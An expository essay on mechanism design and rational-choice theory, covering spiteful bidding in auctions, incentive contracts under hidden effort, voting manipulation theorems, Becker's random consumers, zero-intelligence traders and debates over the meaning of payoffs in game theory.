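*Mechanism Design with Spiteful Agents* (Aradhye, Lagziel and Solan, 2025) describes a 2020 Israeli auction of 5G spectrum in which the telecoms group Cellcom paid 30% more than its competitor Pelephone for an inferior bundle. Cellcom's chief executive tweeted, "We chose not to hurt the others, and they chose to hurt us". This is the losing side's account, and a company may want its competitor to overpay without feeling any spite, because that weakens the competitor later. But this motive has the same effect on bids as spite.

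In laboratory auctions, experimenters can assign each bidder a value and see who bids above it. The results vary a lot. *Spite and Reciprocity in Auctions* cites one experiment in which 58 to 67% of bids exceeded the bidder's value, and several others in which most bids were close to it.

Andreoni, Che and Kim (2007), in *Asymmetric information about rivals' types in standard auctions*, tested whether spite was responsible for overbidding. Groups of four students bid three times with the same values, first knowing only their own value, then also one rival's, and finally everyone's. Bidders who care only about their own profit should ignore this information, but the share of truthful bids fell from 77% to 66% and then to 58%. Students who learned at the second stage that the rival's value was higher than their own overbid 32% of the time, up from 14% before they knew. Once they knew, most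 of their overbids were no higher than the rival's value, and many were just below it, as we would expect from spiteful bidders. People who simply enjoy winning should often have bid higher. Afterwards, 24 of the 40 participants said they had overbid, and half of these volunteered that they did it to reduce the winner's earnings.

Another way to test for spite is to replace the human opponent with a computer, so that there is no other person to hurt. Bartling and Netzer found that people bid about 10% above their values against a human and about 4% above them against a computer. More than half of the overbidding therefore depended on having a human opponent, but spite can't explain the rest.

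Serizawa, Shimada and Tse (2024), in *Toward an Understanding of Dominated Bidding in a Vickrey Auction Experiment*, put more weight on misunderstanding. Their 184 students bid against people or robots, after a quiz that did or didn't contain hints about why truthful bidding is best. The hints increased truthful bidding against both kinds of opponent, while replacing people with robots had a less robust effect. They deliberately used an auction of two identical items, in which the dominant strategy is harder to see, so misunderstanding probably matters less in the ordinary single-item version. Cooper and Fang (2008), in *Understanding overbidding in second price auctions*, also found signs of more than one motive. Bidders were more likely to overbid by a lot when they believed their rivals had much higher values, which suggests spite. Small overbids were more common against rivals with similar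 values, which fits a wish to win.

People also differ in how spiteful they are. Kimbrough and Reiss (2012), in *Measuring the Distribution of Spitefulness*, announced the highest initial bid before asking for final bids, so that losing bidders could raise the winner's price without risk of winning. If the highest bid was 100, a bid of 99 did the most harm. In nearly 70% of cases, people who weren't trying to win either left their bid alone or did the maximum harm. Five participants did the maximum harm every time, and six never did any. An auctioneer who knew the average level of spite would therefore still know little about a particular bidder.

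### Paying for effort that the employer can't see

Employers face a similar problem when they can't observe how hard someone works. Suppose that a worker's effort raises a project's chance of success from 0.4 to 0.8, at a cost to her of c in utility. Her employer sees only whether the project succeeds, and pays her s if it does and f if it doesn't. Her expected utility is 0.8u(s) + 0.2u(f) − c if she makes the effort and 0.4u(s) + 0.6u(f) if she doesn't. Making the effort is at least as good for her when

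0.4[u(s) − u(f)] ≥ c

The contract has to satisfy this condition whatever u is. The employer can conclude that success must pay more than failure, and that the gap in utility must be larger if effort has less effect on the result. But he can't work out the bonus in dollars. If c = 2, the gap in utility must be at least 5, which implies:

| Utility of pay w | Pay for failure | Lowest pay for success | Bonus |
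|---|---|---|---|
| w | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| √w | 0 | 25 | 25 |
| √w | 100 | 225 | 125 |

The last two rows could describe the same worker. When she already gets $100 for failing, an extra dollar adds less to her utility, so she needs five times the bonus. The first row describes a different worker. Her c of 2 is on her own utility scale, so she may find the work more or less unpleasant than the other worker does.

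The condition also assumes that effort reduces the worker's utility by the same amount however much she earns. Bengt Holmström made this assumption in *Moral hazard and observability* (1979), the standard treatment of the problem.

The employer also has to make the job worth taking. Suppose the worker with utility √w could earn $100 elsewhere without effort, for a utility of 10. If the employer could see her effort, he could pay her $144, since √144 − 2 = 10. Because he can't, he needs to choose pay s for success and f for failure so that √s − √f is 5 and her expected utility from pay is 12. He therefore pays her $169 for success and $64 for failure, or $148 on average. The extra $4 compensates her for a risk she dislikes.

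Holmstrom asked when other information could reduce this cost. The answer, now called the informativeness principle, is that a further signal can make both sides better off if and only if it carries information about effort that the result doesn't already carry. In symbols, if x is the result, y the signal and a the effort, the signal is useless exactly when their joint probability can be written as

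f(x, y; a) = g(x, y) · h(x, a)

Effort then affects the result, but once we know the result, the signal gives us no further clue about effort.

Suppose a supervisor visits briefly and writes a good report with probability 0.6 if the worker is making an effort and 0.4 if she isn't, independently of whether the project succeeds. Although the report is often wrong, the employer can use it to lower the worker's average pay from $148 to $147 while leaving her as well off as before and still giving her a reason to make the effort. The employer pays about $169 for success with a good report, $153 for success with a bad one, $110 for failure with a good one and $46 for failure with a bad one. Basing pay on a coin toss wouldn't help, because it would add risk without giving any evidence about her effort.

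In one of Holmstrom's examples, a repairman's pay depends on how long a machine runs, but the machine can also stop because of a part he doesn't maintain. If the owner can find out which part failed, he should pay the repairman more for the same running time when the failed part wasn't one the repairman maintains.

The informativeness principle applies to any worker who dislikes risk, although the size of each payment depends on her utility function. A firm may reasonably ignore a signal that is expensive to collect. Holmstrom also noted that an informative signal may be useless if the firm has already limited itself to a simple kind of contract. *The informativeness principle without the first-order approach* reports that economists regard the principle as the most robust result in this field, and that several have used it to judge whether chief executives' pay is efficient. VoxEU's *Bengt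 Holmström and the black box of the firm* points out that chief executives' bonuses often aren't adjusted for how other firms in the industry did, which seems to conflict with the principle.

### Asking people what they want

There are too many possible mechanisms for a designer to examine one by one. The revelation principle makes the search manageable. The principle is that any equilibrium outcome of any mechanism can also be reached through a mechanism in which people simply report their private information and telling the truth is an equilibrium.

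Suppose two bidders compete in an auction where the winner pays her own bid. Neither minds risk, and each one's value is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100. In equilibrium, both bid half their value. Now suppose a machine takes each bidder's reported value and submits half of it as her bid. Someone with a value of 60 who tells the truth bids 30. Reporting 50 would lower her bid to 25, but she could have bid 25 in the original auction and preferred 30, so she has no reason to lie. The general proof uses the same reasoning. The new mechanism carries out each person's equilibrium strategy for her, so a false report would only make it carry out a strategy she had already rejected.

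The designer still needs to know a good deal. To program the machine to submit half of each value, the designer had to know how likely the various values were and that the bidders didn't mind risk. The private information bidders report must also include everything that affects their choices. If the machine asks only for values, a spiteful bidder may have a reason to misreport hers. Telling the truth may also be only one of several equilibria. According to the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences, Eric Maskin gave the first general solution to this last problem in 1977 by working out the conditions under which a designer can make every equilibrium a good one.

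### The cost of allowing every ranking

Voting rules have to work for a much wider range of preferences than auction rules do. Suppose nine people choose between A, B and C, and the option with the most votes wins. Four of them rank A first, three rank B first, and two rank C first and B second. If everyone votes honestly, A wins with four votes. But if C's two supporters vote for B, they get their second choice instead of their last, because B wins with five votes.

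Gibbard (1973), in *Manipulation of Voting Schemes*, considered voting rules that don't use chance, have at least three possible winners and allow voters to rank the options in any order. He proved that if honesty is a dominant strategy for everyone under such a rule, the rule is a dictatorship, meaning that one particular voter always gets her favourite. Mark Satterthwaite published a similar result in 1975. Gibbard derived his from the more general theorem that only a trivial game form can guarantee every player a dominant strategy whatever the players' utilities are.

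The second-price auction avoids this result because it only has to work for bidders who want to pay less and don't care who wins if they lose, not for every possible ranking. Voting can also be made safe by limiting the preferences it has to handle. Suppose three flatmates want the heating at 17, 19 and 22 degrees, and each is less happy the further the temperature moves from their favourite in either direction. If they set it to the middle of the three requests, honesty is a dominant strategy. The flatmate who wants 22 gains nothing by asking for 30, because the middle request is still 19, and asking for less than 19 could only make the flat colder. We don't need to know how much anyone minds being cold. But if one of them would rather have 17 or 22 than anything in between, the guarantee no longer holds.

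Edward Clarke and Theodore Groves found another exception in the early 1970s, for people whose preferences are quasilinear, like those of the household paying for rubbish. Suppose a bridge would cost $100, and three residents value it at $50, $40 and $30. Each reports a value, and the town builds the bridge if the total exceeds the cost. Each resident then pays the cost minus what the other two reported, so they pay $30, $20 and $10. As in the second-price auction, a resident's report can affect whether the bridge is built but not what she pays if it is built, so reporting honestly is a dominant strategy. However, the town collects only $60 of the $100 it needs. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences notes that such schemes don't generally balance the budget, and that sharing any surplus among the residents would give them a reason to lie.

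A later mechanism does balance the budget, but honesty is a resident's best choice only on average, given how likely the other residents are to hold various values. Some people would also rather not take part, so the town would have to make participation compulsory.

### Designs for people we know little about

To say that honesty is best "on average", we must assume something about what people believe about each other. Bergemann and Morris (2012), in the chapter *Robust Mechanism Design*, object that theorists usually assume too much common knowledge of this kind. They ask when a mechanism can work whatever the participants believe. If the designer has settled on one outcome for each combination of preferences, such a mechanism exists only if honesty can be best for each person whatever the others' private information is, provided that the others are honest too. The original article, *Robust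 mechanism design* (2005), shows that when each person's values don't depend on what others know, this amounts to making honesty a dominant strategy. In that case, a designer who assumes nothing about beliefs has to rely on dominant strategies, and if people may also rank the outcomes in any way, the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem applies.

Employers may also be unsure what their workers can do. Carroll (2015), in *Robustness and Linear Contracts*, studied an employer who knows some of a worker's options but suspects there are others. Suppose a firm pays a salesman 20% of his sales. It knows he could make $50,000 of sales on average with effort that costs him the equivalent of $4,000, leaving him $6,000 of his $10,000 commission. He will choose another option only if it leaves him with at least $6,000 on average. His commission must then average at least $6,000, which requires average sales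 of at least $30,000, so the firm keeps at least $24,000 on average, whatever his other options are.

Carroll proved that, under very general conditions, the contract with the best guarantee of this kind is linear, meaning pay is proportional to output. This may help explain why firms often use simple commissions. But Kambhampati (2022), in *Randomization is Optimal in the Robust Principal-Agent Problem*, showed that the firm can usually improve its guarantee by choosing at random between linear contracts, if it believes randomising protects against the worst case. Both results assume a lot about what the salesman wants, namely that he maximises his average pay minus the cost of his effort and would not give up income to harm the firm.

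Designers can also try to protect a mechanism against spite. Bartling and Netzer did this with an auction in which the winner pays her own bid and every bidder, whether she wins or loses, gets a bonus that rises with her bid. Suppose there are two bidders whose values are equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, and the bonus for a bid of b is b²/200. If the other bidder is honest, someone with value v who bids b has an expected profit of

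(b/100)(v − b) + b²/200 = [v² − (v − b)²]/200

which is largest when b = v. An honest winner pays exactly what the item is worth to her, so she gains only her bonus, and her rival can't reduce it. In the experiment, people's bids in this auction were on average no higher than their values. But the seller has to know how likely the various values are in order to set the bonus, which wasn't necessary in the second-price auction.

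Aradhye and colleagues examined whether a seller could do without that knowledge. They assumed that bidders put their own profit first and harm others only when it costs them nothing. They then looked for single-item auctions in which honest bidding is stable for all possible values and never loses anyone money. In their model, bidders can pay but not be paid. The only auctions that qualify are those in which the seller approaches bidders in a fixed order and offers each a fixed price until someone accepts. For example, the seller might offer a painting to Ana for $80 and, if she refuses, to Ben for $60. Neither can affect the other's price. But if the painting is worth $90 to Ana and $200 to Ben, Ana still gets it. If the seller also wants to treat all bidders alike, or to ensure that the winner never values the item less than a loser does, the only auction left is one that never sells the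 item.

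## Why do incentive explanations work when no one has the desires they assume?

An auctioneer who relies on honest bids needs bidders who care about their own profit. But economists and political scientists also explain behaviour by desires that people may not have. They say that a baker sets her prices to maximise profit, though she follows her father's rules and has never worked out the best price, or that people keep up a custom because it benefits them, though the people would say they do it out of manners or duty. If such explanations predict well, something other than the assumed desire must produce at least part of the behaviour.

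### Reading interests from a position

Rational-choice theory uses economists' models of choice to explain social life. Most philosophers read it as a psychological theory in which a person's beliefs and desires cause her choices. In "Rational Choice and Social Theory" (1994), the philosopher Debra Satz and the political scientist John Ferejohn argue that the theory doesn't require this reading. Protevi (2016) sets out their case in *Lecture notes on Debra Satz and John Ferejohn*. When people's surroundings leave them few options, we can work out their interests from their position without studying their minds. A firm with many competitors has an interest in profit, whatever its managers feel. Peasants on the edge of starvation avoid risks, which we can predict from how little they have.

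The argument depends on substituting one agent for another with different desires. If a greedy manager retires and her successor wants only to fund a church roof, the firm will probably keep pursuing profit. We could explain each manager's decisions by her own reasons, and both explanations might be true, but they wouldn't explain why the firm behaves the same way under both managers.

A radical externalist goes further and denies that mental states cause anything, treating them as posits that we infer from behaviour. Satz and Ferejohn reject this. They accept that the managers have desires, and claim only that the explanation need not say which ones. On their view, which they call moderate externalism, the theory is "most credible under conditions of scarcity", so its success with firms is not evidence that people in general calculate their advantage. Protevi adds the political worry that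 reformers may see behaviour that doesn't maximise as a fault and tighten the constraints until people do maximise.

None of this explains how holding a position leads people to behave as if they had the matching interest. Economists have proposed several mechanisms, which require different things of the people involved.

### Selection among firms

Alchian (1950) argued in *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory* that a manager who can't foresee the results of her decisions can't use "maximise profit" as a guide. One plan may have a higher average profit and another a smaller risk of ruin, and "maximise profit" doesn't determine which she should choose. But her firm can survive without the best plan. Firms that make profits survive and those that make losses disappear, whatever the reasons for their decisions.

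Alchian imagines thousands of travellers who leave Chicago on roads they picked at random. Only one road has petrol stations. An economist who knows which one can predict where people will still be driving after a few hours, and how the traffic will change if the stations move, even though no traveller chose a road for its petrol.

The same reasoning applies to a rise in wages. Suppose a city has equal numbers of two kinds of bakery. Each bakery sells $1,650 of bread a day, and each machine costs $100 a day to run.

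| | Workers | Machines | Daily profit at a wage of $100 | Daily profit at a wage of $150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional bakery | 10 | 2 | $450 | −$50 |
| Mechanised bakery | 6 | 7 | $350 | $50 |

At the lower wage both kinds survive, though one earns less than it could. At the higher wage the traditional bakeries lose money and eventually close, and the average number of workers per bakery falls from eight to six. If a researcher had asked the owners whether they adjust their staff when wages rise, all could truthfully have said no. Alchian concluded that such questionnaires can't refute the economist's prediction, because it is about the population of firms, not any one owner's decisions.

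But survival is weak evidence of good judgement. Alchian borrows an illustration from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off and toss a coin every second for eight hours a day. Each pair stops when the two players' scores are level again. After ten years, about a hundred pairs will still be playing. A firm that has lasted a century may also have been lucky, and we can't tell without knowing how many firms started.

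Selection also works only on methods that somebody has tried. If every bakery in the city had ten workers and two machines, the wage rise would close bakeries or raise the price of bread, but it wouldn't produce mechanised bakeries. Alchian acknowledged this, and thought that firms supply some of the variety by imitating successful rivals imperfectly. The economist Sidney Winter later objected that a firm that succeeds by accident may not keep doing what made it succeed, and that its rivals may not know what to copy. Inefficient firms can also last a long time where competition is weak. The argument is therefore good for predicting the direction of a change among many competing firms, but it gives little reason to think the survivors have found the best method.

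### Consumers who choose at random

Consumers don't go out of business when they shop badly, so in 1962 Gary Becker relied on their limited budgets instead. Suppose a consumer has an income of 100 to spend on two goods that each cost 1 per unit. She spends all of it but picks her combination at random, with every point on her budget line equally likely. On average she buys 50 units of the first good. If its price rises to 2, she can afford at most 50 units, and her average falls to 25. In a large crowd of such consumers, the random differences roughly cancel out, so total purchases fall as the price rises.

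Peck (2006), in *A Quick Look at Becker's Irrational Consumer*, shows that the choices need not be spread evenly. If consumers spend an average share s of their income I on a good with price p, their average purchase is

sI/p

which falls as p rises, whatever the distribution behind s. With s = 1/2, this gives Becker's 50 and 25. The fall isn't only a result of the consumers becoming poorer. If we raise their income to 150, so that they can still afford 50 units of each good at the new prices, they buy an average of 37.5 units of the first.

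These averages are exactly what one consumer with consistent preferences would buy if she always spent half her income on each good. We could write down a utility function for her, although nobody in the crowd has the preferences it describes.

*The economic consequences of homo economicus* (Calnitsky and Dupuy-Spencer, 2013) explains that Becker also considered consumers ruled by habit. Suppose they all try to keep buying as many units of the first good as before. When the price reaches 2, those who used to buy more than 50 can no longer afford as many, and nobody buys more, so the average falls again.

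The result assumes that the average share s stays the same when the price changes. The family that bought more bread when its price rose violated this assumption, because it had spent $3 of its $12 on bread and then spent $6. That family knew exactly what it wanted. The law of demand, which says that people buy less of a good when its price rises, is therefore in one respect more secure for Becker's random shoppers than for rational ones.

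The price also has to change what people can afford. In an example from Econlib, a pedestrian meets an armed mugger and can either hand over his wallet or keep walking. A pedestrian who thinks ahead hands it over, but one who chooses at random is equally likely to do so with or without the mugger, because the threat doesn't remove either option. For the same reason, we can't use Becker's argument to predict how a fine of 10 shekels will affect parents' lateness at a day-care centre. Parents can afford to be late with or without the fine, so it deters them only if they notice it and mind paying.

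Becker took his result as a defence of standard economics, but it also weakens a common argument for it. Economists often say that people behave as if they were maximising utility, and cite as a successful prediction that people buy less when prices rise. Shoppers who choose at random produce the same pattern, so it doesn't favour either account. *Becker random behavior and the as-if defense of rational choice theory* surveys six experiments that used random choice as the rival hypothesis, and concludes that the "as if" defence is weak.

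The result affects judgements of welfare even more. We can learn something about what shoppers value from their purchases if they choose what they prefer, but only about their budgets if they choose at random. *Of Microfoundations (In Memoriam Gary Becker)* (2018) and Calnitsky and Dupuy-Spencer both conclude that someone who relies on Becker's argument can keep the law of demand but loses the usual reason for thinking that market outcomes are good for the people in them. This seems right, but Becker showed only that random behaviour would be enough to produce the law of demand, not that people do behave randomly, so an economist can still defend claims about welfare with other evidence of what people want.

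Israel Kirzner objected in 1962 that Becker had explained how consumers respond to prices but not where the prices come from. If everyone takes prices as given, nobody raises a price that is too low. Kirzner thought price changes required buyers and sellers who revise their plans on purpose.

### Traders who bid at random

Gode and Sunder (1993), in *Allocative Efficiency of Markets with Zero-Intelligence Traders*, tested how much a market depends on its traders having a purpose by replacing human traders with computer programs. They used a continuous double auction, in which buyers can bid and sellers can ask for a price at any time, and a trade occurs when a bid meets an ask. Each buyer had a value for the item and each seller had a cost. The programs chose their bids and asks at random and learned nothing from earlier trades. In one version, the only restriction was that no program could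 buy above its value or sell below its cost, and the other version removed that restriction.

Efficiency here means the total gain from the trades that take place, as a share of the largest total possible. Suppose two buyers value an item at 10 and 6, and two sellers have costs of 3 and 8. The largest possible gain is 7, which occurs when the first buyer trades with the first seller. If the second buyer trades with the first seller instead, those two gain 3, and the remaining pair can gain 2. The total is then 5, so efficiency is about 71%.

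With the no-loss rule, Gode and Sunder's markets came close to 100% efficiency. The example suggests why. The buyer with a value of 10 can make higher random bids than the buyer with a value of 6, so he will usually trade first. A trade between the second buyer and the second seller would destroy value, but it can never happen because no price suits both. Gode and Sunder concluded that the rules of the auction produce the efficiency, and that "learning, intelligence, or profit motivation is not necessary".

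Gjerstad and Shachat, in *Individual Rationality and Market Efficiency*, reject this conclusion. Gode and Sunder had described the no-loss rule as a budget constraint that the market imposes. But an auctioneer can only stop a buyer from bidding more money than she has. The auctioneer can't stop her from bidding more than the item is worth to her, because only she knows that value. A trader who never accepts a loss is already looking after her own interests to some extent, and the programs without the rule did not reach efficient outcomes. Gjerstad and Shachat point out that economists had proved a more general result in 1975, that random proposals lead to an efficient outcome as long as nobody proposes a trade that would make themselves worse off.

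They also deny that prices settled down as Gode and Sunder had reported. In their simulations of the random traders, the median standard deviation of prices within a trading period was 8.53, compared with 1.70 in experiments with people. Programs that used past bids and asks to estimate which offers others would accept, and then chose the most profitable offer, had a median of 1.74. Stable prices therefore seem to need some learning, even if efficient trading doesn't. *Allocative Efficiency and Traders' Protection Under Zero Intelligence Behavior* replicated the original results but found that they depended on a detail of the trading rules that others had overlooked. In *The importance of structural rationality* (2023), Sunder takes the more limited view that some market outcomes are robust to traders' intelligence and others are sensitive to it.

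Gjerstad and Shachat are right that traders in ordinary markets have to apply the no-loss rule themselves. An institution can sometimes apply it for them, as when a shop forbids its buyers to pay more for stock than the stock will sell for. In either case, the programs show that efficient trading needs much less than the pursuit of maximum profit, but not that it needs no motive at all.

### Self-interest on standby

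Most of social life takes place outside markets, without bankruptcies or an auctioneer. Pettit thinks the process assumption, that people act on their own desires, still holds there, but the content assumption, that they mostly desire their own advantage, is harder to defend. We ask friends for help in the name of friendship, and it could be insulting to point out what they would gain. Ferejohn (2002), in *Symposium on explanations and social ontology 1*, reports Pettit's view that a genuine causal explanation of an action has to follow how people actually deliberate, using the concepts of their own culture. An explanation that assumes self-interest seems to fail this test whenever people are thinking about something else.

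Becker suggested that people may pursue their advantage without being conscious of it. Pettit considers this outrageous as a general claim, because it would make self-deception the normal human condition. He proposes instead that self-interest is often on standby. People usually follow habit and custom, but when doing so seriously threatens their interests, "alarm bells" ring and they start to consider those interests. Suppose you return phone calls because it would be rude not to. If one caller began to take up an hour of your day, you would probably think about the time you were losing, which you had never considered before, and stop.

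Pettit compares this to a ball that rolls straight between two rows of posts. The posts never touch the ball, so they don't explain why it started rolling or why it is still rolling straight. But they would push it back if a gust blew it sideways, so they explain why its path is resilient. In the same way, self-interest might explain why a custom would survive various disturbances, even if it played no part in starting the custom or keeping it going from day to day.

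Most people who drive on the right, for example, do so from habit, but anyone who drifted to the left would quickly find a reason to return. Slavery in the United States is a more controversial example. Historians have explained it by economic interest, though slave-holders described what they did in terms of religious duty. On Pettit's account, both could be correct. A sense of religious duty may have guided slave-holders' everyday conduct, while their economic interests explain why slavery withstood its opponents until the Civil War.

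### Has anyone shown a mechanism?

The philosopher Jon Elster had raised a similar problem for functional explanations in sociology, such as the claim that societies have religious rituals because rituals promote solidarity. Even if rituals promote solidarity, the claim doesn't explain how this benefit causes societies to have them. Pettit calls this the problem of the empty black box, and thinks rational-choice theory has the same problem.

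The mechanisms differ in how well they meet this objection. Becker's needs a budget that people can't exceed, which is easy to confirm. It also needs an assumption about how they spend it, such as a constant average share, which we would have to test against their purchases. Alchian's needs many firms, some variety among them and the closure of those that lose money, all of which we can observe in a particular industry. Satz and Ferejohn require a structural explanation to be compatible with at least one account of what individuals do. That is a sensible minimum, but it doesn't show that the mechanism in that account actually operated.

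Pettit answers that there is a mechanism that would start up under certain conditions. This answer needs evidence about what happens when those conditions arise. Pettit accepts that the question is empirical, and he relies mostly on a long tradition of political thought which holds that few people can resist an opportunity to gain at others' expense. He also recognises that a benefit alone doesn't explain why something persists. Some sociologists have argued that unequal rewards persist because they fill important but unattractive jobs. If those rewards began to disappear, everyone might notice the loss, but no individual could bring them back. The explanation works only if a government or some similar body would step in to restore them.

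Some evidence comes from research by Donald Green and a colleague on white Americans' opposition to court-ordered busing, which sent children to schools in other neighbourhoods to end racial segregation. They found that self-interest had little or no effect on people's opinions about busing, but a significant effect on who joined protests against it (Johnson 1996, *How Not to Criticize Rational Choice Theory*). Johnson suggests that answering a survey requires almost nothing of people, so they can easily give an opinion that has little to do with their own situation. This is what we would expect if self-interest stays in the background until a choice requires more of them. Green concluded instead that people think differently when they form attitudes than when they weigh reasons to act. The finding fits both views, and it doesn't show whether self-interest would bring people back to a custom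 they had begun to abandon.

### Green and Shapiro's charge

Green is better known in this debate for *Pathologies of Rational Choice Theory* (1994), written with Ian Shapiro, which attacked the theory's record in political science. Johnson reports their charge that theorists most want results that hold whatever people's tastes are, but that such results are "few and far between". One example they give is Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem, which proves that no rule for combining individual rankings of three or more options into a group ranking can meet a short list of reasonable conditions. Green and Shapiro argue that, with so few such results, theorists fall back on assuming particular goals and, when that fails, turn to models in which people lack information.

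Johnson replies that Arrow's theorem shows that some things we might want from a collective decision are incompatible. It doesn't explain anyone's behaviour, so it is a poor model for explanations. Explanations have to specify people's goals, attitudes to risk and knowledge, because consistency alone (thin rationality) is "nearly empty". On this view, a theorist who assumes that politicians want re-election isn't retreating from anything, and one who models missing information is trying to describe the situation accurately.

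This answers the complaint about assuming goals, but it doesn't show that results without such assumptions are common. Becker's theorem does explain something without them, but only where prices limit what people can buy. Green and Shapiro's more serious complaint is that theorists can change the assumed goals after a prediction fails. Johnson defends the practice, arguing that we should respecify the model and try again before giving up the assumption of rationality. That is reasonable if there is evidence for the new goals besides the behaviour they are meant to explain. Without such evidence, some set of goals will fit almost any result. Johnson grants that rational-choice theorists have done too little systematic testing.

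Satz and Ferejohn's approach can supply some of that independent evidence. We can see from the rules of an election that a party needs votes to hold office, before we know anything about its campaign. In their reply to Green and Shapiro, who had criticised work on both electoral competition and voter turnout, Ferejohn and Satz defend the search for universal explanations but allow that a single mechanism may govern only certain kinds of choice. If they are right, the theory should explain competition better than turnout, because a party that ignores what voters want is likely to lose office, whereas a citizen who votes out of duty gives up only an hour or so.

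## Are a game's payoffs what the players want or what they are paid?

Suppose Alice and Bob are strangers who play a game once, for money, in a laboratory. If both cooperate, they get $3 each. If both defect, they get $1 each. If only one defects, the defector gets $5 and the other gets nothing. Alice would earn more by defecting no matter what Bob does, but she cooperates.

Alice may have cooperated by mistake, because she misread the table or gave it too little thought. But the table lists only material payoffs, meaning the money each player receives, whatever they think of it. If Alice would rather they both got $3 than get $5 herself while Bob gets nothing, she wasn't in a Prisoner's Dilemma, and cooperating may have been sensible. Gintis (2005) describes how a group of experimenters came to favour this kind of explanation and to model cooperators as rational people who care what others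 earn. Jamison (2011), in *Games with Synergistic Preferences*, also thinks the fault lies in how people apply game theory, not in the theory itself.

But the same explanation is available for every cooperator. If cooperating always proves that a player wasn't in a Prisoner's Dilemma, then the claim "players in a Prisoner's Dilemma defect" can never turn out to be false. Some game theorists think this is how the claim should work.

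### Payoffs as a record of choices

The best-known of them is Ken Binmore. *The Revealed-Preference Interpretation of Payoffs in Game Theory* (Lehtinen 2011) quotes his account at length and criticises it. To fill in Alice's payoffs, Binmore asks what she would do if she knew that Bob was going to cooperate. If she would defect, he gives that outcome a larger number than mutual cooperation. He then asks what she would do if she knew that Bob was going to defect. If she would defect again, knowing Bob's choice evidently makes no difference to hers, so if she is consistent she will also defect when she doesn't know what he will do.

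On this account, Alice's payoffs are derived from her choices, so Binmore calls it a fallacy to say that she chooses an option because its utility is higher, like saying that a runner was fast because the results list her first. If Alice cooperates in the Prisoner's Dilemma, then, someone has written down the wrong payoffs. Binmore concludes that the long dispute over the game rests on "the simplest of misunderstandings".

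The account appeals to anyone who wants to leave preferences open, because the theorist doesn't have to find out whether Alice wants money, revenge or a present for her sister. It also enforces a useful rule that payoffs stay fixed during the analysis. Binmore distinguishes building a model, which means writing down the players' strategies, information and payoffs, from analysing it, which means working out what players with those payoffs will do. If Alice feels sorry for Bob, the payoffs should already reflect it, so the analysis is too late to raise the point. Lehtinen accepts this rule, which many game theorists adopted before Binmore, but points out that it doesn't require payoffs to come from choices. A theorist could get them by asking Alice, or by guessing, and still keep them fixed during the analysis.

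### What choices in a game can't reveal

In *Revealed preference, belief, and game theory*, Hausman (2000) argues that economists should abandon the notion of revealed preference. He thinks they were right to want a testable theory but wrong to conclude that it must avoid all mention of people's mental states. The mistake is especially clear in games. In an example of Hausman's that Lehtinen retells, Darcy must decide whether to propose to Elizabeth. His payoff is 2 if he doesn't propose, 3 if he proposes and she accepts, and 1 if she refuses.

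With these payoffs, Darcy should propose if he thinks Elizabeth is more likely than not to accept. But nothing he does could reveal that he prefers acceptance to refusal, because only she chooses between them. If he says nothing, he may not want to marry her, or he may want to very much and expect a refusal. We can't tell which without knowing what he believes.

A player's choice can even suggest the opposite of what she prefers. In one of Lehtinen's games, the first player moves left or right, and then the second player picks one of two outcomes. The first player's payoffs are listed first.

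| First player's move | Outcomes the second player can pick |
|---|---|
| Left | A (2, 4) or D (0, 3) |
| Right | B (3, 2) or C (0, 3) |

The second player picks A if the first player moves left and C if she moves right. The first player therefore moves left and gets 2. Her favourite outcome is B, but she gave up on it because the second player would never have picked it. An observer who sees her end up with A when B was also available might wrongly infer that she prefers A.

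Binmore could answer that his procedure uses the choices Alice would make if she knew Bob's move, not the choices she makes in the game. Lehtinen thinks this is a sensible account of what payoffs mean, but that it loses both of the advantages Binmore wants from it. The theory was supposed to mention only observable behaviour, but nobody observes a hypothetical choice. Defection was also supposed to follow by definition, but Alice doesn't know Bob's move when she plays, so her hypothetical choices belong to different situations and don't settle what she will do in this one. She would also pick mutual cooperation over mutual defection if she were offered that choice, and that doesn't show that she will cooperate in the game.

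Lehtinen agrees that we should expect players in a true Prisoner's Dilemma to defect, but for a different reason. If 3, 0, 5 and 1 really are Alice's utilities, defecting is dominant, so it has the higher expected utility whatever she believes Bob will do. The prediction that she will defect also assumes that she is rational, which may be false. A confused player could cooperate even in a true Prisoner's Dilemma.

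Binmore would reply that someone so inconsistent has no utilities, so we could never have written down the table. Lehtinen's best evidence against this is that Binmore doesn't apply the same standard to other games. Backward induction means working out a game from its last move to its first, as in the game with outcomes A to D. Binmore doubts that it is always rational, and has complained that any behaviour fits it "if we are allowed to fill in the payoffs after the event". The same complaint applies to dominance. It seems better to say that cooperating in a true Prisoner's Dilemma is possible but irrational, since otherwise we could never find someone making that mistake in an experiment.

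### Can we say that she defects because she wants to?

Lehtinen agrees with Binmore that a utility of 5 isn't a reason for doing anything, but holds that the preference it represents may well be part of what makes Alice defect. Beckmann (2005), in *Preferences, Counterfactuals and Maximisation*, defends a similar reading, in which preferences determine choices, and argues that it suits games better because players have to reason about moves that nobody makes. On this reading, the description of each outcome must include everything that matters to the player. Dietrich and List (2012), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, defend the more general view that preferences and beliefs are real, as electrons are, even though we can't observe them directly.

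On this view, "Alice defected because she preferred $5 to $3" is an ordinary causal claim, and it is false if she defected by pressing the wrong button. We can make the claim without knowing why she wanted the money, but it does commit us to saying that some preference affected what she did, which Binmore hoped to avoid.

### Choosing against your own preference

In *Rational Fools* (1977), Amartya Sen challenged the practice of putting every motive into the payoffs by distinguishing sympathy from commitment. If Alice cooperates because leaving Bob with nothing would upset her, she acts from sympathy. Her welfare depends on his, so we can lower her payoff for that outcome. But suppose she would enjoy the $5 and never think of Bob again, and still cooperates because she believes it is wrong to take advantage of him. Sen called this commitment, and thought it could lead a person to choose an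 option she knows is worse for her than another available to her.

Binmore wants theorists to include commitment in the payoffs too when they build the model. In a later example of Sen's, a guest takes an apple from a bowl of two but declines when only one is left. Her preferences seem inconsistent, since she chooses an apple over no apple in the first case and the reverse in the second. Binmore replies that we have described the options badly. Taking the last apple is a breach of etiquette, and her choices are consistent once we treat it as a separate outcome.

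Lehtinen agrees with the new description but asks how anyone could have arrived at it. The woman's choices show only that something differs between the two bowls, and we need to know about manners to work out what it is. An observer who revises the description only when choices look inconsistent will also miss other errors. Lehtinen imagines a man who loathes milk and always refuses it at home, but has heard that his hosts will be offended unless he drinks two glasses. He manages two on his first visit and one on the next. If we record only whether he took milk on these visits, his choices are consistent, and we wrongly conclude that he likes it.

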